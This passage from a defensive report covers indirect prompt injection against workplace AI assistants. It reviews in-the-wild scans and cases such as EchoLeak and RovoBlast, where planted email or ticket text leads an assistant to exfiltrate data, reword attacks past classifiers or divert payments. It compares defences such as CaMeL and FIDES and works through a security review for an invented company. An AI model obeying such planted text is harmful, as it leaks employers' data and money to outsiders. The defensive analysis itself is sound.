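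Other examples contained instructions for AI agents to delete databases, buy running shoes or praise a spa. Unit 42 rated each one by the harm its author seemed to intend, because it had little information about which methods succeed. A "critical" rating therefore does not mean that any agent followed the instructions. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%.

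Forcepoint followed in April with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes instructions on live sites for AI systems to reveal secret keys, delete files or send money. One page gives steps for a $5,000 PayPal payment. The same site appears in Unit 42's report, so adding up the two teams' cases would count it twice.

Sewani treats all ten as weaponised attacks, but some look more like jokes or puzzles. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. The request for a secret key comes with an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in hacking contests. Sewani also infers organised tooling from wording that recurs across sites, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern.

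#### Google's 32% rise

Google searched a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month for common injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check what remained. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%.

Google did not give the counts behind the 32% rise, which could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than methods researchers had already published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale, but it expects both the number and the sophistication of attacks to grow.

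Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two April reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Freestone (2026) went further in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writing that attackers were now using indirect prompt injection against working AI systems, through documents and emails as well as web pages. Google and Forcepoint had reported hostile text on web pages, which is evidence of attempted attacks but not of successful ones against email assistants.

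#### Few of the injections seek data

Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that Google's report lacks. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were attempts to obtain data, with nine aimed at an AI system's standing instructions and four at other secrets.

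Many of the rest were defensive. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Site owners had placed most of the text on their own pages. Many of these apparent attacks are therefore part of a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content.

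These searches all start from known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" (Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963), so they can miss attacks worded differently. Aim worded the EchoLeak email as an ordinary request to an employee, and the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study avoided such phrases altogether. Phrase searches find careless attackers most easily, so the low sophistication that Google reported may partly reflect its search method.

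#### Signs of criminal interest

Other reports describe campaigns with a clearer motive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two that the security company Zscaler documented. In one, the attackers posed as a source of software documentation to run a payment scam, and in the other they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Every outsider has to get the agent to retrieve their content, and both groups made this more likely by first pushing their pages up the search rankings. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

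Campaigns like these could reach a workplace assistant that opens web pages, as Rovo and Slackbot can. They differ from a hostile email that sits in a company mailbox until an employee's question leads the assistant to read it. No public scan covers private mailboxes, so the web figures don't measure how common such emails are.

### The missing victims

None of the attacks on workplace assistants described so far has a publicly confirmed victim. Slack, Microsoft and Cato each reported no sign that the flaws in Slack AI and Copilot had harmed customers.

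Criminals also have little reason to use these attacks if older methods work. An attacker can set up a fake login page without knowing how Copilot searches a mailbox, and can reuse the password it captures. According to Google, attackers used to find indirect injection exotic and difficult, and even the AI systems they hijacked often failed to carry out the harmful action. Google thinks this could soon change, because AI systems have become more capable and attackers can use them to automate their work.

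The usual reply to sceptics is that such a theft leaves little for the victim to notice. EchoLeak needed no click and kept the hostile email off Copilot's list of sources. A record of the RovoBlast attack would have looked like ordinary research. In both cases the assistant used an employee's permissions, so a company that later found its data for sale might blame a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

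That reply has limits too, because it could explain away any lack of reported attacks. Stolen data is valuable only when someone uses it, and a criminal who demands a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft. Vendors can also search their own records once they know what an attack looks like.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence that few have occurred if thefts rarely become public. Suppose each theft has the same chance q of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all N thefts stay hidden is then (1 − q)^N. If q is 1%, there is a 61% chance that 50 thefts would all stay hidden, but less than a 1% chance that 500 would. If q is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that 500 thefts would all stay hidden.

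Nobody has measured q. The lack of known victims is reasonable evidence against large-scale theft, since a single investigation could expose a whole campaign. It is much weaker evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen companies, which a search for familiar phrases on public web pages would also miss.

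## Which defences still work when anyone can write what the assistant reads?

A company that catches a member planting hostile text can close the account and discipline the person, but an outsider whose email address is blocked can write from a new one within minutes. Lists of banned websites have the same weakness. Administrators have been able to exclude up to 1,000 web domains from the pages Copilot draws on since July 2026, according to Microsoft's *MC1411435* (2026), but an attacker can cheaply register a new one.

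Defences against outsiders therefore have to work even when the attacker's identity is unknown. They can act on the incoming text, on what the assistant can access, or on what it can do and send out.

### Classifiers that screen incoming text

Copilot's own classifier missed EchoLeak's email, which read like an ordinary request. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), the company added another classifier to Defender for Office 365, its email security service, in July 2026. It is on by default for customers with the more expensive plans. Defender treats a message containing an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The same article adds that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the employee has access to, and that shared mailboxes can receive outside email. One hostile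 message to a support address could therefore reach many employees' assistants.

Screening email doesn't stop attacks that arrive through an uploaded file, a hostile link or a guest's chat message. Even in email, attackers may try to get past a classifier by changing their wording.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewording a hostile text helps the attacker. The researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated jobs such as paying a bill, booking travel or posting in a chat. They combined 57 user tasks with a range of attackers' goals to make 389 test cases. In each case they tried a standard hostile text, then had a second model rewrite it over six rounds. They did not tell the second model which defence was in place, only how often each version had worked.

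PIGuard is a classifier that scores each sentence and deletes those that look like injections. In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it stopped every standard attack, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. In one successful attack, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard deleted most of the standard attack's text, which addressed the AI directly. The rewritten version looked like part of the bill and listed a small fee and new account details for the payee. It contained no obvious command, so PIGuard didn't delete it and the agent paid the attacker.

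PIGuard also deleted harmless sentences that the agent needed. With no attack under way, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 43.9%. Retraining a classifier on the new attacks would help for a while, but Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker can then repeat the rewriting process against the retrained version. To do that, the attacker needs some feedback. Someone diverting payments can count the ones that arrive, but an attacker who plants false answers may never find out whether any employee received them.

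### Marking text by source and training the model

Another defence, called spotlighting, leaves the text intact and tells the model where it came from. The software puts markers around outside text and instructs the model never to follow commands between them. Reddy and Gujral propose this for Copilot, putting tags around email from external senders.

Marking adds almost no overhead and works the same way wherever the software can recognise text as outside content, but it is weak. In Ma and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate of rewritten attacks only from 52.4% to 46.8%. This fits Ye and colleagues' findings about labels.

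Training the model to ignore embedded commands has achieved much more. With no other defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against the newer GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. This training takes little away from employees, and a company can benefit from it by choosing a more resistant model. But these attacks went through only six rounds of rewriting. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study, an attacker with more feedback got another Claude model to send unauthorised email in nearly every scenario.

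A company that runs its own model can also defend it by altering its internal activity. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) identifies a pattern of activity that appears when a model treats retrieved text as an instruction, then subtracts it whenever the model reads text returned by a tool. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 47.5% to 7.9%, while the model kept about 94% of its normal usefulness. Against AutoDojo's rewriting attacker, the rate fell from 67.3% to 17.5%.

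CounterSteer worked much less well when the attacker only wanted to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the account number on a payment. With 24 wordings to try in each of 18 such cases, the attacker succeeded in 13. Against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, the attacker succeeded in only one of the 18. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that overcame SecAlign in up to 88% of cases on another test. That attack used the model's internal calculations, which an outsider emailing a company with a commercial assistant would not have.

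### Keeping outside email out of retrieval

An assistant cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads. In June 2026 Microsoft began rolling out a setting in Purview, its data protection software, that stops Copilot from summarising outside email or using it in answers. The setting is off by default. Microsoft says employees can still receive and read the email.

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, the setting covers email from every domain the organisation has not listed as its own. It would have blocked EchoLeak whatever address the attacker used. But it also stops Copilot from processing email from customers, suppliers and partner companies, and a sales team might find little use for Copilot without those messages.

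Copilot still uses files in SharePoint and OneDrive, so it can read a stranger's document once an employee saves it there. A colleague who forwards an outside email probably creates a similar gap, because the forwarded copy comes from an internal address.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a less drastic rule, under which the assistant uses internal sources by default and outside ones only when the employee explicitly asks. An employee could still ask for a summary of a supplier's email, and that email could contain an attack. But the assistant would no longer retrieve a stranger's message to answer a question about annual leave, so an attacker would gain nothing from covering many subjects in one email, as Aim did.

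### Permissions, exit routes and approval

Narrow permissions limit the loss from a successful attack, whatever the attacker's position, but they do not make an attack less likely to work. They also stop the assistant from helping with material it can't open.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave mainly affects outside attackers. Reddy and Gujral recommend a checkpoint between the model and the screen that would remove links to unapproved domains, hold back text that looks like a password or a long encoded string, and allow only simple formatting.

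Reddy and Gujral also drew up a chart of which measures should stop which steps of EchoLeak. Only controls on web addresses and images, along with human review, are marked as stopping the final theft. The chart reflects their judgement, as they ran no experiments. It marks internal-only retrieval as failing to stop the theft, which conflicts with their argument in the text that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context cannot start the attack.

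Human approval can stop an attack from any position if the person notices something is wrong. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Reviewing requests also uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Separating the reader from the planner

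All the defences that act on text depend on someone or something recognising an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes instead that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This does not depend on recognising the attack, because ordinary software blocks the harmful action even if the model is completely fooled.

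Willison proposed one way to do this in 2023, using two models. One plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
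2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or a document, it gives the text to the second model, which returns a value such as a date or an address.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the software checks those records against written rules and allows or refuses the call.

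Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the project X plan to the address in the supplier's latest email. The program finds the email, extracts the address and sends the plan. A hostile email cannot add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. But the attacker can put their own address in the email, and with separation alone the program would send them the plan. CaMeL's last two steps are meant to catch this, since the records show that the address came from an untrusted email and that its owner has no right to read the plan.

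Some requests don't fit this design. If an employee says, "Do everything on the list Tom sent me," nobody can write the program without first reading the list. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. Requests like this are also the most dangerous. In Ma and colleagues' test, PIGuard let through 54.2% of rewritten attacks when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases.

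### Tracking where data came from

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2025, takes a more flexible approach. The planning model may read untrusted text, but from then on the software limits what the model can do. This is called information-flow control, an old technique from computer security.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a defence with three steps. First, the software labels every piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the model combines several pieces, the software labels the result untrusted if any source was untrusted, and allows only people who could read all the sources to read it. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against the rules and decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the employee. An attacker can influence what the model writes but cannot change the labels.

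#### An outside email in the project X question

In this invented example, Ana asks about the status of project X. The assistant finds the project plan, which Ana, Ben and Chloe may read, and an email from someone outside the company. The email was addressed only to Ana, so the people who may read it are Ana and the sender. The people who may read an answer based on both are

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, sender} = {Ana}

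The answer is also untrusted, because one of its sources was. Kolluri and colleagues describe two rules that cover most situations. The assistant may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It may send data if the same is true, or if every recipient already has the right to read the data. The table applies these rules, with the software set to refer some refused actions to Ana and block others.

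| What the assistant tries next | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show Ana a plain-text answer | Allowed | Ana may read both sources |
| Search more company files for Ana | Allowed | Searching sends nothing out, and the new files' labels join the others |
| Open a web address the model has just written | Blocked | The address could carry the plan to an outside server |
| Display an image from an unapproved server | Blocked | The browser's request could carry the plan |
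| Reply to the sender, or write in a ticket the sender can read | Blocked unless Ana approves | The sender has no right to read the plan |
| Post the answer in a channel with Ben and Chloe | Blocked unless Ana approves | Ben and Chloe did not receive the email |
| Change the project's budget | Blocked unless Ana approves | The email may have prompted the change |

Ana gets her answer, and the stranger gets nothing even if the email completely controls the model. The software does not need to classify the email as hostile or safe.

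The row about Ben and Chloe shows the drawback. Both are allowed to read the plan, so the assistant could have posted the answer without asking if it had found only the plan. It had to ask because it also found one irrelevant email. An outsider could presumably make the assistant ask for approval all day by sending enough mail, which would encourage Ana to approve requests without reading them.

FIDES can reduce this problem by hiding the email from the planning model. It stores the text under a short name and lets a second model, which has no tools, extract only what the task needs in a fixed format. If the task needs a delivery date, the second model can return only a date. The attacker can lie about the date but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

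#### Where the tracking fails

Labels do not ensure that an answer is true. If the email falsely says that project X is on schedule, the assistant may tell Ana so. At best, the software can show her that part of the answer came from outside the workspace.

The labels also have to be correct from the start. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) states that FIDES treats any unlabelled source as trusted and public. A developer who connects a customer mailbox and forgets to label it therefore leaves that route unprotected.

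Narisetty and colleagues point to another weak assumption, that everything in the user's message is trustworthy. An employee may paste a stranger's text into a question, and a link like RovoBlast's would have the same effect unless the software labelled the link's text as untrusted.

A malicious member may also go unnoticed. Microsoft's connector for GitHub labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. If a workspace assistant did the same, text planted by a member would count as trusted, as would text planted by a guest or partner user who can write in the private area. This risk is easier to accept for members than for outsiders, because the company can identify and remove a member. A company with many guests might prefer to label their messages as untrusted and handle more requests for approval.

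Finally, the tracking can miss information that leaks through the structure of a program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example from CaMeL, in which a program changes a value only if some condition is true. An unchanged value reveals that the condition was false, but the software attaches no label because the line that would have changed the value never ran. A single yes or no is seldom very useful, but the guarantee covers only the information that the software tracks.

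### How much usefulness do hard limits cost?

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. The table gives their results with GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model on which the differences between defences are easy to see.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Rewritten attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each outside text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
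| Spotlighting | Puts markers around outside text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A second model removes instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for each task, and code enforces them | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | A model plans the steps and checks later ones against the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
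| CaMeL | Separates planner from reader and tracks data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details that came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The rewritten attack sometimes did worse than the standard one because the team required it to differ from every existing attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

The four defences at the bottom restrict what the agent can do, and none let through more than 8% of rewritten attacks. CaMeL stopped them all, but with it the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Progent and ROPE seem to strike a much better balance between blocking attacks and letting the agent work. Several of the AutoDojo team also developed ROPE, so tests by other groups would be useful.

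On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness with both models. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on this benchmark because CaMeL needs extensive rules for each type of work. An earlier study that tested CaMeL on the benchmark recorded no successful attacks and no completed tasks.

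The team also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, the ones most like a workplace assistant's job. The agents handled the long documents in these tasks so poorly that in 52.9% of cases neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted.

#### Conflicting figures for CaMeL

Other accounts report a much smaller loss of usefulness from CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' own finding that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

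The developers used o3, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o-mini, which may explain some of the difference, but capability can't explain all of it. In Ma and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of tasks without a defence, more than any other model, but only 38.6% with CaMeL. A company considering this kind of design would have to measure the drop in completed tasks with its own model and its own employees' requests.

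#### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues accept that hard limits can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but they think the usual comparison is unfair to such limits. The unprotected agent in these tests acts without asking anyone, while many real products require a person to approve every important action. Software that tracks its sources needs to ask for approval only when an action breaks a rule.

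They therefore counted how many approvals agents would need on AgentDojo. Basic source tracking reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing how many tasks were completed. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

Prudentia can also prompt the employee to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the employee confirms the email once and the agent does all ten. This avoids nine interruptions, but one careless approval covers everything in the email, including any text the employee did not see.

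### Google's combination of both approaches

Google uses hard limits and filters together in Workspace, its office software. Gavish describes fixed rules that clean up web addresses, restrict how the assistant may combine tools and require users to confirm certain actions. A central system controls these rules, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

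Google backs up the rules with classifiers, with a separate model instructed to spot attacks, and with training that teaches Gemini to ignore commands in retrieved text. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations on them to retrain and test these defences. It measures each defence's effect by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off.

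Gavish says training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no rates. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the fixed rules and how much from the model.

### Hard limits or layers of filters?

Zenity calls training, filters and written instructions an "imaginary boundary", according to The Decoder. Zenity argues that they make an attack less likely to work, while a hard limit makes the action impossible.

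Layers of filters can look stronger than they are. If three filters each catch 90% of hostile emails independently, only one hostile email in 1,000 gets past all three. An outsider who sends 1,000 differently worded emails would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The filters are also unlikely to be independent, because an email that reads like ordinary business may get past all of them. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers tried to break twelve published defences of this kind and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

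Hard limits have had less of this kind of testing. Narisetty and colleagues warned that the developers of hard limits, like those of filters, had tested them mostly against fixed sets of attacks. They then attacked Progent, using a small open model as the agent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, since they used a weak model and a single type of adaptive attack. In Ma and colleagues' main test, rewritten attacks also rarely succeeded against CaMeL, with a success rate of at most 1.8% on each of the five models.

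The best argument for relying on filters and training is that a hard limit may add little to a model that already resists attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the success rate of rewritten attacks from 1.8% to 0.5%, but completed tasks fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. Few companies would accept that trade-off for an assistant that only summarises documents. But a 1.8% success rate is too high for an assistant that can pay suppliers if strangers can try as often as they like. Payments are also the kind of action where checking with an employee first is least disruptive.

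Filters can also prevent harms that limits on actions do not, especially false answers. A classifier that quarantines a hostile email prevents both the theft and the false answer, whereas FIDES would let Ana read the false answer.

A company can restrict some tasks more than others. Under source tracking, an assistant that has read only the company's own documents can share them with colleagues who already have access. The limits begin to matter when outside text enters the context, so they mainly make the assistant less useful to people who work with outsiders all day, such as sales and support staff. These staff are also the most exposed to attack, and probably the first to complain. Zenity says vendors often relax hard limits under competitive pressure.

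## What should a security review ask?

A company has to know whose text its assistant reads before it can choose between filters and hard limits, but an ordinary security review may not reveal this.

### What a conventional review covers

When a company considers a new online service, its reviewers usually ask how people log in, whether the vendor encrypts data, which security certifications it has, and how user permissions work. For an AI assistant, they may also ask where the model runs and whether anyone will train it on the company's data.

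Atlassian publishes answers to several of these questions for Rovo. *Manage Rovo access* says that the company encrypts the data its AI features send. Atlassian also says that Rovo follows the permissions customers have already set and that outside model providers do not receive customers' data for training.

An outsider can steal data even when logins, permissions and encryption all work as intended. In the RovoBlast attack, the employee had logged in and had permission to open everything Rovo read. Encryption would not have helped, because it protects data from people who intercept it, and here the assistant was sending the data straight to the attacker. Reviewers still need to ask about logins and permissions, which concern the people who use the assistant, but they also need to ask who can write the content it reads.

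Some companies never review the security of their AI assistant. Buying software often triggers a review, but Atlassian adds Rovo automatically to eligible sites on its paid plans, with no separate purchase, and everyone in the organisation then has access. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reported that many organisations already had AI agents in use without their security teams' knowledge.

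The nine steps below apply to any workplace assistant. The example is Larkfield, an invented 500-employee company that makes heating controls. Its assistant reads the company's chat, its employees' mail and a public support desk. It uses delegated access, so it can open whatever the employee asking can open.

### Step 1: List every source and everyone who can write in it

Each system's administrator can easily list the people who log in to it, but other people may also be able to write to it. Larkfield's chat administrator first counted 500 members, 14 guests and 9 partner users from a parts supplier. She then found that three channels had email addresses, so anyone who learned an address could put text in the chat.

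| Source | Who can write in it | Can an outsider's text get in? | When the assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 500 members, 14 guests, 9 partner users | No, unless someone pastes it | When a question matches |
| Email sent to a chat channel | Anyone who knows the channel's address | Yes | When a question matches |
| Files uploaded to chat | Whoever wrote the file | Yes, if someone uploads it | When a question matches, or an employee asks about the file |
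| Employees' mail | Anyone | Yes | When a question matches |
| Support tickets and attachments | Anyone who fills in the public form or emails the support address | Yes | Whenever support staff use the assistant to answer one |

Four of the five sources can contain an outsider's text. The last column shows how much the attacker has to guess. An attacker who emails an employee has to hope that someone asks the assistant a question that matches the email, but one who submits a ticket knows that support staff will deal with it.

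Reviewers should also list text that the assistant treats as part of its own set-up. Pluto Security found that Claude Tag automatically loads a file of project instructions from any connected code repository it opens. Claude refused the harmful instructions the testers planted in this file but followed harmless ones. Anyone who can change the file can therefore influence how Claude works, including a junior programmer whose change a colleague approves without much thought.

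### Step 2: List what the assistant can read and do

Under delegated access, the assistant can read different things for each employee. Checking all 500 employees would take too long, so Larkfield checked one typical employee in each department and the few people with the widest access.

When working for a support employee, the assistant could read her mailbox, the private channels she belonged to, every public channel and every ticket. Separate administrators had given her these permissions for different parts of her job, and nobody had decided that one program should read all of it together.

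The assistant could also open web pages, draft emails for an employee to send, and post replies in tickets. Larkfield had let it post routine ticket replies without approval, to save time.

When an assistant has an agent identity, reviewers need to list its permissions in each place where people use it. For every Claude Tag bundle, Tenable recommends recording which connectors it has credentials for, which channels or workspaces it covers, and who can direct Claude there.

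Reviewers should write down the combined access each channel has, because looking at one bundle at a time can still give the wrong answer. If the workspace and the channel each supply a credential for the same service, Claude uses only the channel's. But according to Pluto Security, Claude adds together the code repositories from every bundle that applies. A channel with a bundle for one repository can therefore inherit access to all the company's code from a bundle for the whole organisation.

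### Step 3: List the exit routes

Larkfield found five:

- a public reply in a ticket
- the tool that opens web pages
- an image in an answer
- a link in an answer
- an email

The first three could send data out without anyone's approval. An employee had to click the link or send the email.

A list of permitted websites does not control every way data can leave. If Claude Tag can write to a code repository, what it writes leaves through the connection to GitHub, which the list does not restrict. The list may also fail to block websites. Pluto Security found that Claude can reach a site if any one of three settings allows it, so a strict list in one bundle has no effect when the setting for the wider environment permits every site.

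### Step 4: Find combinations that join outside text, private data and an exit

Larkfield had five exits and four sources that could contain an outsider's text. The assistant could read private data whichever source and exit an attacker used, so all 4 × 5 = 20 combinations met Willison's three conditions for data theft.

The reviewers ranked the possible attacks by how many people could start the attack, how likely the assistant was to read the text, how much data the employee could access, and whether anyone had to approve the last step. They ranked a support ticket that led to a public reply first, because anyone on the internet could submit one, support staff would almost certainly have the assistant read it, and the attacker could read the stolen data in the reply. Cato Networks demonstrated this kind of attack on Atlassian's connector in 2025.

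Even if the model followed planted text in only 0.2% of hostile tickets, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who submitted 300 of them over six months would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. Larkfield receives about 3,000 tickets a month, so those 300 would be less than 2% of the six-month total and might not stand out.

### Step 5: Check what each setting really disables

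The support manager suggested turning the assistant off in the support desk. But a setting like this may only remove the assistant's buttons from one program, without stopping the assistant from reading tickets.

Administrators can block Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, for a single app, for example, but the Jira apps, including the support desk Jira Service Management, share some AI features. If an administrator blocks Rovo for one Jira app, that app keeps Rovo's search, chat and content-creation features as long as any other Jira app on the same site still has Rovo. Atlassian also states that if AI is active for any app on a site, Rovo can use data from every app there.

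Under these rules, blocking Rovo for Jira Service Management does not by itself keep customers' tickets from reaching it. An employee who asks Rovo a question in Jira could still get an answer based on a stranger's ticket. The Hacker News reports that organizations on the Enterprise plan have newer controls, which can also limit Rovo to certain groups of users. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* gives the same warning about shared features for the older version of those controls.

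An administrator's changes may also not take full effect at once. Atlassian warns that changes such as turning AI off do not take effect immediately, and anything Rovo has already written stays in place. With Claude Tag, a removed connection remains available in conversations that are already running. An administrator who tests the removal in a new conversation would see it work and might not realise that an older conversation still had access.

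Sometimes the result does not match the documentation. In *Rovo blocked but still working*, a post on Atlassian's customer forum, Tingström (2026) described blocking Rovo for all apps and finding that it still answered employees' questions. The post doesn't establish the cause, which could have been a delay, a missed setting or a fault in Rovo. A short test would have shown any customer whether they had the same problem.

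Instructions to the model are not settings in this sense. An administrator can tell Claude Tag never to share customer data, but Pluto Security notes that Anthropic's documentation describes such instructions as unenforced guidance.

#### What Larkfield changed

Larkfield's administrators disconnected the support desk from the main assistant instead of depending on the support desk's switch. They set up a second assistant for support staff, with its own permissions. This assistant can read the current ticket, earlier tickets from the same customer's login, and the company's published help articles. It can post plain-text replies, but it cannot open mail or chat.

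The administrators also turned off the main assistant's tool for opening web pages and blocked images from outside servers, which removed two ways for data to leave.

Support staff used to ask the assistant whether engineers had discussed a customer's fault in chat, and it would put the answer in the reply. Now they have to ask the main assistant separately and write that part of the reply themselves.

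### Step 6: Send harmless marker text from each position

A marker is a made-up fact that appears nowhere else in the company, such as the name of a nonexistent meeting room. The tester plants a different marker from each attacker position, then has an employee ask the assistant about that fact. If the assistant repeats it, text from that position can reach the model.

The test measures only whether a stranger's words reach the model, so it needs no hostile instructions. A company can assume that the model will sometimes obey such instructions, and can use the test to check the rest of the system.

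Larkfield planted markers as a member, as a guest and as a partner user, and also from a private email account, through the public support form and in a file that an employee uploaded. The tester also made a link that opened the assistant with a harmless question already typed in, to see whether it would answer before the employee pressed a key.

Before the change, the main assistant repeated the ticket marker to an engineer who had never used the support desk. All 500 employees had permission to view tickets, so a hostile ticket could have reached any of them, not just the 25 support staff.

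After the change, the tester submitted another ticket with a new marker, and the main assistant still repeated the marker, this time to the support manager. The support desk had emailed her a copy of the ticket, and the assistant had found it in her mailbox. Larkfield then limited these notifications to the ticket number. In the next test, the marker no longer appeared.

A test can also miss a readable marker by chance. If the assistant retrieves the marker for only one question in five, ten questions will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), and the tester would need 14 questions to bring that below 5%. Asking directly about the invented fact is quicker, because the search will then very likely retrieve the marker if the assistant has access to it.

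#### Testing the exits

To check some of the ways data could leave the workspace, the tester can ask the assistant to open a harmless page on the company's own web server. If the request appears in the server's records, data could leave the same way.

In July 2026, Pluto Security tried to get Claude Tag to connect to a page on a site that Pluto controlled and the customer's settings did not permit. Anthropic's proxy refused the connection and recorded the refusal. In other attempts, Claude itself declined to make the request. Nothing reaches the site in either case, so a tester needs the network log to tell whether the proxy or Claude stopped the request. The difference matters because another wording might persuade Claude but would not change the proxy's rule.

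#### The risk left at Larkfield

| Combination | What Larkfield changed | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket, a support employee's mail and chat, and a public reply | A separate support assistant has no access to mail or chat | Get a false promise, such as a refund, into a reply |
| An email, an employee's private data, and a web page or image | The main assistant no longer opens pages or displays outside images | Put a link in an answer and hope the employee clicks it, or cause a false answer |
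| An uploaded file, an employee's private data, and a web page or image | The same | The same, if someone uploads the file |

Seven of the 20 combinations remain. Six are in the main assistant, where outsiders' text can still arrive through email, channel email and uploaded files, and data can still leave through links and sent emails. All six require an employee to click a link or press send. The seventh is in the support assistant, which can reveal little beyond what the customer could already see.

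The count leaves out some risks. A hurried support employee may paste a whole ticket into the main assistant for an explanation, which again puts outside text in an assistant that can read her mail and chat. Larkfield can tell staff not to do this but can't reliably prevent it. Closing exits also did not reduce the risk of false answers. Larkfield accepted that risk for ordinary questions and told its finance staff to confirm any change of bank details by phoning a number already on file.

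### Step 7: Check that the logs show what shaped an answer

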